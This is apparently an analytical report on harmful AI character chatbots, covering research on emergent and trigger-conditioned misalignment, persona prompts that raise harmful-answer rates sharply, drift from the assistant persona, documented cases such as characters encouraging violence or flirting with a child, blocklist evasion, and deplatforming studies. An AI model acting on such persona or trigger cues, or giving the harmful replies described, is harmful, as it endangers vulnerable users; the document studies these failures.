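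The formula assumes that users prefer agreement from both characters. In practice, a model may also carry the habit of agreeing over to characters that weren't in the training data.

Wang and colleagues ran a related experiment with an automatic grader instead of users. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers in one area at a time, such as insecure code or bad legal advice. The model became misaligned in other areas too, and a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its written reasoning. The grader supplied only a score, so the model must have drawn the persona from what it had already learned. But rewarding wrong answers is a much cruder incentive than rewarding replies that people like, so the experiment doesn't show that approval would bring out the same persona.

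### Why role-play weakens refusals

Developers train general-purpose models further to play one particular character, a helpful and harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where this character sits among the others a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five prompts per role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the answers that expressed the role well enough.

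The researchers then looked for the direction in which the averages varied most. In all three models, this direction ran from theatrical and fantastical roles, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and analysts. The models' default assistant was close to the professional end. They defined the assistant axis, essentially a persona vector for being the assistant, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the fully played roles.

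Playing a character usually moves a model away from the assistant, and much of its safety seems to depend on staying close. Lu and colleagues asked three models harmful questions with and without prompts that assigned a persona likely to comply. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without a persona and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with one. Steering the models back toward the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, often without making them refuse outright. A model playing an eco-extremist, for example, suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. Because steering changed the answers while the persona prompt stayed the same, distance from the assistant appears to be a cause of the harm.

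An instruction to stay in character can also conflict with an instruction to refuse certain requests, because a refusal usually sounds like the assistant rather than the character. Training for convincing role-play rewards the model for staying in character.

Models can also leave the assistant persona without a role-play prompt. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with code and writing but drifted from it when users talked about emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. With one distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Companion characters start further from the assistant persona, and many of their conversations are emotional.

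Lu and colleagues tried to limit the drift with activation capping:

h ← h + a × max(τ − h·a, 0)

Here a is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and h·a measures how far along it the model currently is. If that value falls below a threshold τ, the formula adds just enough of the axis to raise it to τ. Otherwise it changes nothing. Capping cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of knowledge, math, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The tests did not cover role-play, so a character platform would have to check whether a capped model can still play its characters convincingly.

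Role-play weakens some refusals more than others. Deng and colleagues ran their rebuilt characters on GPT-4.1 and collected 17,305 exchanges between users and the characters. A moderation classifier flagged 9.6% of the exchanges for violence, 6.7% for harassment and 0.4% for self-harm, but only 31 exchanges for sexual content or hate. The flags cover users' messages as well as the characters' replies, and some of the flagged content was ordinary fiction.

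Characters rarely refused violence. Sukuna, a manga villain, urged on a user who was describing a dismemberment. Walter White, the drug dealer from *Breaking Bad*, told a user from the study's most distressed group that he would choose death over prison. But Angel Dust, an adult-film performer in the series *Hazbin Hotel*, turned down a sexual request with a joke. Nothing about that character suggests prudishness, so the refusal probably came from the training of GPT-4.1, the same model behind the characters that went along with violence. Deng and colleagues give examples of refusals but not rates for each character, so we can't tell how consistent the pattern was.

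### When a tendency depends on the character

None of this means that the definition is irrelevant. A model may have a harmful tendency that appears only with certain characters, in which case the definition is a cause as well. Suppose a tendency depends on some cue in the definition, and let f be the share of conversations that contain the cue. The overall rate of harm is then:

r = f × r₁ + (1 − f) × r₀

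r₁ is the rate of harm with the cue, and r₀ is the rate without it. A general tendency has a high r₀, so it shows up whichever character the model plays, while a conditional tendency has a low r₀ and a high r₁.

The original emergent misalignment results are evidence for a general tendency, because the test questions contained no character. Character.AI's two neutral characters also gave harmful replies at a high rate, which supports the same conclusion, though both were romantic partners. Lu and colleagues' results are more mixed. Roles further from the assistant were more likely to produce harm, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, but distance from the assistant accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

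Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, provide the clearest evidence for conditional tendencies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

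A cue can also trigger misalignment after an attempt to repair the model. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and GPT-4o then looked normal in standard tests. When they asked it to format its answers like the code in its original training data, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, although still only 0.41%. Betley and colleagues trained a model on flawed code meant for teaching, and it also passed the standard tests. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated that training with GPT-4.1, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned if the questions mentioned a class.

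In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They wanted the persona to appear only with that instruction, and without it the models almost never claimed to be Hitler. But with "When roleplaying, be funny!" some of the models claimed to be Hitler in up to 90% of answers, while others never did. This happened only when the questions asked for an answer format from the training data, and it was much rarer when the training instruction was worded differently. Still, an instruction to play a funny character is the kind of thing people write in a character definition, and a moderator would see nothing wrong with it.

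Sometimes the cue is a single word. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had three models fill in psychological questionnaires as each of 300 personas, which consisted only of a race, gender, age and income level. The table shows how many points higher or lower male personas of each race scored than otherwise identical white male personas. Submissiveness scores can range from 16 to 80 and aggression scores from 29 to 145.

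| Persona and scale | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men, submissiveness | +5.9 | +11.8 | +5.0 |
| Asian men, aggression | −10.3 | +9.2 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Black men, aggression | +1.1 (not significant) | +21.3 | +7.7 |
| Indigenous men, aggression | +3.0 (not significant) | +32.5 | +10.3 |

All three models made Asian male characters more submissive, so the stereotype probably comes from something their training data has in common. The results for aggression varied much more from model to model. The prompts mentioned neither trait, so the models added them, though questionnaire answers may not match how a character behaves in a long chat.

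These tendencies depend on the persona's stated race, but they could affect every character that mentions its race. Meta shut down Liv, an AI profile that described itself as a "proud Black queer momma of two", after critics called it a caricature. Whether the caricature came from the profile's instructions or from the model, the shutdown did not change the model's associations with the word "Black".

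How well deletion works against a conditional tendency depends on how common the cue is. Suppose the rate of harm is 8.7% with the cue, as in the fishing question, and zero without it. If one conversation in a thousand contains the cue, the overall rate is 0.0087%, and deleting the few characters responsible would remove all of it. If half of all conversations contain the cue, as might be true of romance on a companion platform, the overall rate is 4.35%. Moderators would then have to identify the cue and delete the characters behind half of the platform's conversations.

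## What happens on a platform after a character is removed?

After a platform removes a character, a user can quickly publish a similar one. Graphika's *Character Flaws* describes how people who don't know how a chatbot works can make and release a harmful character within minutes on Character.AI, SpicyChat, JanitorAI and similar sites.

Several removals on Character.AI are publicly documented because reporters and users searched the site before and after. A similar character found later may be one that moderators missed or a replacement that someone published after the removal. Some replacements are copies renamed with a spelling or nickname that a name filter doesn't catch.

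### School shooters and "Diddy parties"

In October 2024, Gazetteer SF's *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, 'Diddy party' simulators* described at least six characters that let users attend a "Diddy party", a reference to the musician Sean Combs's parties, which had become linked to allegations of rape and sex trafficking. Together, the six characters had more than 600,000 chats, and the most popular had over 84,000. The site also hosted at least 16 versions of Adam Lanza, the Sandy Hook school shooter, and 20 of Salvador Ramos, who attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas.

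After the reporter's inquiry, Character.AI took down the Diddy parties, the Sandy Hook simulations and characters modelled on Jeffrey Epstein, Harvey Weinstein and others. Its output filter had already blocked some of one Diddy character's replies, but the reporter could get a new reply with one click. If every reply is harmful and the filter has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, at least one of five will get through about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

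Two months later, Futurism found dozens of popular characters based on mass killers, some with hundreds of thousands of views. The killers included Lanza, Ramos and Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014. Characters based on Rodger had seemed to be unavailable on the site in October. Character.AI deleted the characters that Futurism had named in an email. The company later said in a statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the characters' creators had violated its terms of service.

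Many other characters stayed up. By February 2025, Character.AI had emailed a 14-year-old user an invitation to chat with a character based on a recent school shooting, according to Best of AI's *Character.AI Says It's Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* (2025), which summarizes Futurism's reporting.

In March 2026, Futurism ran a simple keyword search and again found characters based on Lanza, Rodger and the two Columbine killers, along with seven other attackers. One account had published 24 characters based on real killers, with their names and pictures. Most of these characters could have been left over from 2024, but somebody must have created the Rickard Andersson character after the earlier deletions, because he attacked a Swedish school in February 2025. People were still publishing characters based on school shooters, and the platform's filters were not blocking them.

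In the same month, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test in which Character.AI's characters helped users find targets and weapons 83.3% of the time. Futurism, which covered the test, didn't report which characters gave those answers. If ordinary characters did, deleting every character based on a school shooter would not fix the problem.

### Harry Potter and the other Warner characters

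Users were the first to notice the next large removal, in late 2024. Characters from *Harry Potter* disappeared, and fans filled the platform's Reddit forum with complaints. Dupré reported in *Users Furious as Character.AI Deletes Countless Beloved "Harry Potter" Chatbots* that one deleted Severus Snape had 47.3 million chats. Characters from *Game of Thrones*, the DC comics and Looney Tunes also disappeared. Warner Bros. Discovery holds film or television rights to all of these.

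Character.AI confirmed the removal a day later but didn't say whether Warner had asked for it. The company cited copyright law and its own rules, and promised to add the removed characters to its blocklists.

The deletions seem to have followed names. Most characters called "Ronald Weasley" were gone, while most called "Ron Weasley" remained. "Husband Snape", "Dad Snape", Dobby and Tom Riddle also survived. Dupré's follow-up, *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They're Not Coming Back*, adds "Sirius Orion Black" to these examples and notes that users were getting around the removal by calling Harry Potter "the boy who lived". TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* found characters named "Harold Putter" and "Dany Dragonlady".

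Some of these were probably older characters whose names the search missed, but the workarounds are replacements for removed characters. As with Sherlock Holmes, a creator only has to make clear which character the model should play. A blocklist that covers every spelling of the name would still miss descriptions such as "a boy wizard with a scar".

This removal also didn't target harmful behavior. The 47.3 million chats show how popular Snape was, but not how many of the conversations were harmful. The cuts especially affected Daenerys Targaryen, a lead character in *Game of Thrones*. Megan Garcia had recently sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an intense attachment to a Daenerys character. If the model tends to foster such attachments when it plays a romantic partner, it can also do so as "Dany Dragonlady".

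### The Disney letter

In September 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the letter referred to an earlier report by two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, that described grooming and sexual exploitation by characters on the site. No Film School's *Disney Sends Character.AI a Cease and Desist* quotes passages in which Disney objected to the use of its copyrights and the damage to its reputation.

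Character.AI removed the characters that Disney had flagged. Elsa, Darth Vader and Mickey Mouse disappeared, but users could still find Hannah Montana and Percy Jackson in early October, according to Synnistry's *What Disney's Cease and Desist Means for Character.AI*. This account comes from a single blog post, but it is consistent with a company deleting only the characters a rightsholder lists.

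In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use*, the company also said it wanted rightsholders to bring their characters to the platform. A licensed Elsa would solve the copyright problem but could still be unsafe for a child to talk to.

Accounts of what came next are much less reliable. Nastia's *Character.AI Bots Deleted in Mass Moderation Wave (February 2026)* describes the removal of Disney, Marvel and Star Wars characters, as well as original and public-domain characters, on 18 February 2026. It adds that some characters had been removed in December, restored and then removed again. Nastia competes with Character.AI, and its post relies heavily on users' complaints. It also gives inconsistent figures for the number of deleted characters, "thousands" in one place and "hundreds" in another. RoboRhythms' *Character AI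 Keeps Removing Avatars and How to Get Them Back* also gives the figure as "thousands". A large removal probably took place, but the reports of its size and of the restored characters are closer to rumor.

### Epstein characters

The Epstein characters have the longest record. Character.AI removed some in October 2024, after the Gazetteer SF inquiry. A year later, a reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, easily found one called "Bestie Epstein". The Bureau's article, *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children*, reports that it kept flirting with her after she said she was a child. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the character had more than 3,000 conversations. Character.AI removed it and the other characters the Bureau had flagged.

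In February 2026, the tabloid site RadarOnline reported about 20 Epstein characters, some with altered spellings such as "Jeffrey Epste1n" (*Jeffrey Epstein — How Internet is Being Filled With Vile Chatbots*). The following month, a character with the ordinary spelling, "Jeffrey Epstein", had hundreds of interactions. Barrientos's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* reported 7,000 for an "Epstein Island RPG" and nearly 10,000 for a "Ghislaine Maxwell". Another scene was called "EPSTEIN 8TH MARCH", which suggests that it was days old. One title combined Epstein with Diddy, 17 months after the Diddy party chatbots were removed.

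RadarOnline is a weak source and Barrientos's account is second-hand, so the exact counts may be wrong, but the broader finding doesn't depend on them. Two newsrooms found Epstein characters a year apart, with a removal in between. The removal may have missed "Bestie Epstein", or someone may have created it afterwards, but either way a search for the surname would have found it.

An outsider can only occasionally tell whether a character survived a removal or was created afterward. In March 2025, Garcia found characters based on her dead son on Character.AI. The company removed three, but a fourth, called "Sewell", still appeared, according to *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (Nolan, 2025). The fourth seems to have survived the removal. The character based on the Swedish attacker was certainly new. For most of the others, we would need to know when they were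 created.

### A model of removal and replacement

Survivors and replacements have different causes, but both add to the number of harmful characters people can find on a given day. Suppose λ (lambda) rule-breaking characters appear each day, including replacements, and each stays up for T days. Then λT characters are up today, because only those that appeared in the last T days remain. This is a case of Little's law, a result from queueing theory, and it also holds when T is an average.

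If each of these characters has v conversations a day, the platform's daily number of harmful conversations is:

H = λT × v × h₁ + C × h₀

Here h₁ is the share of the rule-breaking characters' conversations that contain harm, C is the number of daily conversations with all other characters, and h₀ is the share of those that contain harm.

In a hypothetical example, 100 rule-breaking characters appear each day and each stays up for ten days, so 1,000 are up at any time. Each has 200 conversations a day, and 80% of these contain harm, which makes 160,000 harmful conversations a day. The other characters have 50 million conversations a day, which add 1 million harmful ones if 2% contain harm, or 50,000 if only 0.1% do.

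| Change | Harmful conversations a day if h₀ is 2% | Harmful conversations a day if h₀ is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,160,000 | 210,000 |
| Remove characters twice as fast (halve T) | 1,080,000 (−7%) | 130,000 (−38%) |
| Make other characters safer (halve h₀) | 660,000 (−43%) | 185,000 (−12%) |
| Remove every rule-breaking character at once (T = 0) | 1,000,000 (−14%) | 50,000 (−76%) |

If h₀ is 2%, even perfect moderation would leave 86% of the harm, but if h₀ is 0.1%, faster removal is the better choice. The two options are equally good when C × h₀ = λT × v × h₁, which in this example happens when h₀ is 0.32%, or about one conversation in 310.

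We don't know whether h₀ on a real platform is above or below 0.32%. Juneja and Lomidze found that 35.7% of replies on Character.AI were harmful, but they used scenarios designed to bring out harm. As a very rough guide, suppose that 35.7% of conversations on risky subjects contain harm and that other conversations contain none. Then h₀ would reach 0.32% if about 0.9% of ordinary conversations turned to such subjects. A small difference in what users talk about could therefore change which measure works better.

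The comparison also understates the benefit of changing the model a little, because the table assumes that such a change helps only the ordinary characters. The rule-breaking ones usually run on the same model. If retraining halved h₁ as well as h₀, total harm would fall by 50% in both columns, more than halving T would achieve in either. Retraining might reduce h₁ by less than that, since a definition that describes a murderer works against the training.

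The seriousness of the harm matters too. If a harmful conversation with a rule-breaking character were ten times as bad as one with an ordinary character, halving T would cut total harm, weighted by seriousness, by 31% even with h₀ at 2%, while halving h₀ would cut it by 19%.

### Single sweeps, blocklists and popular characters

In the model, a single round of deletions has only a temporary effect. If the platform deletes all 1,000 rule-breaking characters today and changes nothing else, 100 new ones appear each day, and after ten days there are 1,000 again. Over those ten days there are on average 500 fewer than usual, which prevents 10 × 500 × 200 × 0.8 = 800,000 harmful conversations. With h₀ at 2%, the platform normally produces that many in about 17 hours. For a lasting improvement, the platform has to keep finding such characters sooner, which lowers T, or stop people from publishing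 them, which lowers λ.

A blocklist lowers λ, but the number of rule-breaking characters may not fall if renamed copies take longer to find. Suppose the blocklist stops 80 of the 100 characters a day, and half of those creators give up while the other 40 publish under an altered name. Now 60 appear each day. If moderators also search by name, they may take 20 days to find each renamed copy instead of 10. The number of rule-breaking characters is then 40 × 20 + 20 × 10 = 1,000, the same as before the blocklist. An odd spelling probably also hides a character from some users, so v would fall.

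Names and descriptions can mislead moderators in other ways. Futurism found suicide-themed characters whose biographies often mentioned "suicide prevention" but which romanticized suicide in conversation. One discouraged the reporter from contacting a hotline (Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). A keyword filter can't separate these characters from ones that give decent support, so a person or a classifier has to check the replies.

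Suspending creators is another way to lower λ. In October 2024, Character.AI reportedly suspended the creator of a character based on a murdered teenager. This works best against prolific accounts, such as the one with 24 characters depicting killers. Lee and Joseph collected 2.1 million English greetings from around a million users, or about two characters per user, so suspending a typical creator would remove very few characters. A suspended user may also be able to open a new account.

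The figure of 200 conversations a day is an average, and use varies widely between characters. Snape had 47.3 million chats, the most popular Diddy party 84,000 and "Bestie Epstein" about 3,000. Suppose that one of the 1,000 rule-breaking characters has 40,000 of their 200,000 daily conversations. Deleting it would prevent 32,000 harmful conversations a day, as many as deleting about 250 of the others. A replacement starts with no chats and no place in the site's rankings, so it may take a long time to win back that audience, if it ever does. Takedowns are most useful against characters like this, if moderators find them early.

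These reductions hold only if users stop having harmful conversations altogether. In the example, halving T takes 100,000 conversations a day away from rule-breaking characters. If users have those conversations with similar characters that moderators haven't noticed, and 40% still contain harm, the reduction in harmful conversations drops from 80,000 to 40,000 a day. Some users leave for less restricted services, as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found after Character.AI tightened its rules, and the platform's own figures don't include any harm that happens there.

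Nobody outside the company can estimate λ or T from the Character.AI cases, because reporters saw the site on only a few days. The company's records of when each character appeared, when it was removed and how many people used it would be enough to estimate both. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, and it is unclear who will get those records. State attorneys general are already trying to stop the company from auctioning its users' chat histories (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*).

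## What does research on earlier takedowns show, and does it apply to chatbots?

Social networks and police forces began removing harmful accounts, groups and websites long before character platforms existed. Researchers have measured the results of these removals, which they call deplatforming. They haven't reached a consensus on whether it works, as *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes, partly because the removals they studied differed so much.

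### Removals that reduced harm

In June 2015, Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking overweight people that had more than 150,000 subscribers. That summer it also banned a racist forum with over 20,000 subscribers. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues tracked 22,211 people who had posted in r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 who had posted in the racist forum. They paired each person with a user of similar forums that Reddit had not banned, matching them on account age, number of posts and the score that other users had given their comments. They measured hate speech by counting words distinctive of the two banned forums, after removing by hand the words that people mostly used harmlessly.

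After the ban, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matched controls. The remaining members posted about as much as the controls did, but the gap in hate words between the two groups shrank by 91%, and by 81% for the racist forum. Many members became more active in other subreddits, where hate speech did not rise significantly. The word lists would miss any insults people adopted later, and the study couldn't follow those who left Reddit.

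After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, its members almost immediately founded copies such as r/fatpeoplehate2. Reddit banned some of them, and the rest died out within weeks. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (Saleem and Ruths, 2018) credits both Reddit's administrators and subreddit moderators with stopping these attempts quickly.

In each of six operations against hate organizations, Facebook removed several hundred core members at once. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied 26,359 people who had seen or engaged with the removed members' posts. The operations took place at different times, so the researchers could compare each audience with the audiences of organizations that Facebook hadn't yet disrupted.

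People had seen an average of 4.9 hateful posts per day, and that number fell by almost 0.5. They also saw less hate from accounts that Facebook had not removed. The quarter of the audience that had viewed the organizations' posts most often reacted at first by viewing and writing more hate, but within about two months they had also dropped below their earlier level. The study covers only Facebook. Both researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook and did not release the data on individual users.

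Short studies can give the wrong impression. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) reports that Facebook mentions of David Icke, a British conspiracy theorist, rose 84% in the week after Facebook removed him. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) compared Google searches and Wikipedia page views for banned influencers with those for influencers banned later, and found that bans reduced attention across the web, not just on the site that imposed them.

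### Users who moved elsewhere

When Reddit banned r/Incels in 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in 2020, both communities moved to websites of their own. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it. With no control group, they fitted one straight line to daily activity before the move and another to activity after it, then measured the jump between the two.

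Average daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and by 73% in the incel community. Posts per person rose because enthusiasts moved to the new sites and almost everyone else did not, rather than because the bans had energized people. The researchers looked for identical usernames on the old and new sites and found 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 incels. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit, and most of them posted less after moving.

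The Trump community also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favorite targets, such as Democrats, the share that a classifier rated as toxic rose 42% from its earlier level. The incel community showed no significant change.

The Parler shutdown had a less encouraging result. Parler was a social network associated with the far right and conspiracy theorists. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, used panels of people who let a market research company track their browsing. They compared 344 Parler users with 652 people who had used similar sites but had spent little or no time on Parler. The effect of the shutdown is a difference in differences:

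δ = (change among Parler users) − (change among the others)

The subtraction removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups, such as the news from Washington. On a given day, Parler users became 10.9 percentage points more likely to visit another fringe site on a computer and 15.9 points more likely on a phone. Their total use of fringe sites, including Parler, did not change significantly.

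The results differ from those for the Reddit communities partly because the researchers measured activity differently. The Reddit study counted posts on one new site per community, so it missed people who went elsewhere or read without posting. The Parler study counted visits to ten other services, including Gab, Rumble and Telegram. Parler's users also had less reason to give up, because those services were already running when Parler went down.

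A removal can also harm people on the site where the banned users go. Many users banned from Reddit went to Voat, a similar site with looser rules. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) studied Voat's general-interest forums and found that its humor forum became twice as toxic as Reddit's. Toxicity on Reddit stayed stable over the same years.

The evidence on individual users is mixed. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, found that people who moved to Voat were generally less active there. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites an analysis in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab. Such moves are hard to trace. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) found Voat users discussing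 migration after Reddit acted against several communities, but could not establish which individuals had moved.

### Sites that came back

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members have organized harassment campaigns, often against transgender people. In September 2022, after a public campaign, Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum from attacks designed to overload it. Several other companies followed, including some of the world's largest network operators. The forum was completely offline for a week in September and another in October.

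*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) analyzed all 10.1 million of the forum's public posts. By the end of the year, activity had stabilized at about half its earlier level. Activity on a rival forum didn't change significantly, so the drop wasn't part of a general decline, and few members seem to have moved there. Members had used Telegram while the forum was down and returned when it reopened.

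About 87% of the forum's casual members left, but half of its 5,159 heaviest posters stayed. Almost 1,500 newcomers joined, and in their first two weeks their posts were at least twice as toxic as usual. The owner built his own protection system and eventually moved the forum to a hosting company he had founded. The people campaigning against the forum had mostly lost interest within a few weeks.

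Police have had similar trouble with "booters", websites that rent out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. A subscription can cost a few dollars a month. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) found in *DDoS Hide & Seek* that attacks fell only temporarily after the FBI closed 15 booter sites in December 2018.

Four years later, police seized the websites of 48 booters, about half of those in operation. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that 25 came back, half of these within 19 hours. Most used a web address very similar to the old one. In May 2023, police seized 11 sites, including nine that had returned after the first round, and all 11 came back.

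Many customers did not follow the returning sites, which had 80–90% fewer visits than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but still recovered within about six weeks. Customers could turn to new booters or to the two largest, which police had failed to close and which accounted for over half of the attacks booters reported. The second round had no statistically significant effect on attacks.

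If attacks fell by 30% for the full six weeks, the first round prevented about 3.5% of a year's total (0.3 × 6 / 52). This estimate may be too high, because attacks sometimes fall around Christmas anyway.

### What makes a removal last

The table compares these cases. The results measure different things, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Case | Target | Alternatives for users | Result |
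|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 2015 | Whole forums | Other subreddits, copies of the banned forums | Hate-word gap down 81–91% |
| Facebook | Several hundred leaders at a time | Little sign of any | About 10% fewer views of hateful posts |
| r/The_Donald | One forum | A site its moderators had prepared | 55% fewer posts, more toxicity |
| Parler | A whole social network | Ten similar services | No significant change in fringe use |
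| Kiwi Farms | One forum's technical services | Telegram, then the forum itself | Activity halved |
| Booters, 2022 | 48 websites | Surviving and new booters | 20–40% fewer attacks, for about six weeks |

Closing Parler and half of all booters (sites that sell denial-of-service attacks) had less lasting effect than banning forums on Reddit, because users of the closed sites could still move to similar ones. The size of the target doesn't explain the difference.

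After a takedown, it is easy to get a new web address but hard to win back visitors, as the returning booters found. Chatbot characters are similar. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) report in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* that creating a character on Character.AI requires only a name and a greeting. Half of the 5.76 million characters they collected had 733 or fewer messages each. For a selection of 1,468 of the most popular, the median was 28.8 million messages. A copy of a popular character therefore has little chance of matching the original's audience.

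Copyright enforcement shows the limits of acting against one copy at a time. US law protects a website from liability for its users' uploads only if it removes material that rightsholders identify and has a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. If someone else uploads the same film an hour later, the rightsholder may have to send another notice. Some large video sites compare new uploads with a stored digital fingerprint of the film, but this method relies on the copy having the same pictures and sound. Two chatbot definitions can describe the same wizard without sharing a sentence, so a fingerprint of one won't reliably catch the other.

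Repeated removal works best for a company that controls the place where the copies appear. Reddit could close each new version of r/fatpeoplehate, while the police had to find booters across many hosting companies and countries. The police also had a harder target in the second round of booter seizures, because the less committed operators had already quit. Character platforms have the same kind of control as Reddit, but it only helps if they act. Kieserman and colleagues reported a Character.AI character described as a "pedophile", and it was still online several months later.

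Whether a removal covers the whole network also matters. Thomas and Wahedi argue that removing an organization's leaders together leaves nobody to help returning members find one another. A partial removal may also benefit related accounts that stay up. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that deplatforming on Twitter was associated with a larger share of tweets from related right-wing influencers, though political events could have contributed to the rise.

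Characters don't need leaders to regroup, but after a single deletion the same search will still find any near-copies.

### When a model writes the replies

Reddit users wrote their own posts, so when Reddit banned a forum, it could also ban the people who posted there, or they could stay and behave differently. On a character platform, the underlying model generates the replies, and removing a chatbot leaves that model in place.

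After Reddit's bans, much of the improvement came from people who stayed and used fewer hate words. They may have feared another ban or ended up in forums with different norms. A model with fixed weights doesn't change when a character is deleted, so removing Coach Brandt has no effect on how the ballet teacher behaves.

On Facebook, people saw less hate even from accounts that the company had left alone, probably because the removed leaders had influenced how others posted. Chatbot characters don't normally read one another's conversations, so deleting one has no such effect on the rest. Deleting a character could indirectly affect later models, because it ends a source of conversations that the company might use to train them, but this effect is probably small.

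Users of a deleted character may also find it easier to carry on than members of a banned subreddit did. Former r/fatpeoplehate members who moved to another subreddit met people who had not come to mock strangers, and moderators who could ban them. A user who switches characters on the same platform is still talking to the same model in another role, and nobody else is in the private chat to object. If the model tends to agree with risky plans, the user can soon get the same agreement from the new character.

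Booters are a closer parallel in one respect, because some have little attack capacity of their own and resell attacks from larger services. Police saw automated orders keep arriving at the seized addresses, and 97% of them were for ten services. Deleting a character leaves the model running, much as closing a small reseller leaves its supplier running. A supplier's closure affects all of its resellers, at least until they find another supplier.

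Like chatbots, many AI image and video generators are variants of a shared underlying model. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted videos made with popular openly available models on Civitai, a site where people share models and their output. One model family, Wan 2.x, accounted for 94% of the videos labelled as adult content. People adapt such models to produce particular kinds of images or to imitate particular people, and a site can delete these variants one by one. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites investigations suggesting that about 5,000 deepfake models moved to the site Hugging Face after Civitai banned deepfakes of real people.

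Kamachee and colleagues contrast two image generators from 2022. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, and kept the weights on its own servers. The researchers found no evidence that people had used it on a large scale to make sexual images of specific individuals. Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, whose training data included a substantial amount of sexual material, and users could easily switch off its filter. Variants of Stable Diffusion became widely used to make such images.

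The two releases differed in too many ways to show which safeguard mattered most. Control over the weights must have helped, though, because a developer can't repair copies that other people have downloaded. A character platform has that control over its own private models.

### Creators who write abusive characters on purpose

The comparison with banned accounts works better for a creator who sets out to write an abusive character. The platform can warn or suspend that person, or report them to the police, and a suspension removes a source of new character definitions.

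Suspending an account may also affect more characters than Lee and Joseph's average of about two per user suggests. Kieserman and colleagues started with a list of characters that Character.AI had selected, then collected everything else their creators had published, and found an average of 17 characters per creator. A few very productive creators may account for much of that average.

People can also lose interest or fear the consequences. After the first round of booter seizures, which came with several arrests, 23 of the 48 services never returned. One operator wrote that the income was risky and unsustainable, and another offered the source code for sale. A creator who publishes an abusive character for amusement may be easier to discourage than someone who earns money from attacks. But the owner of Kiwi Farms kept rebuilding his forum despite months of pressure, and an anonymous creator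 who loses an account has much less to rebuild.

Facebook's method may suit groups of such creators. Cristina López G., who co-wrote Graphika's report on harmful characters, told a reporter that some users are forming communities that teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards. A platform could remove such a group's accounts and characters together, so that no remaining members can pass on the definitions there. Members could still share definitions on a service the platform doesn't control.

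### Where Character.AI's users went

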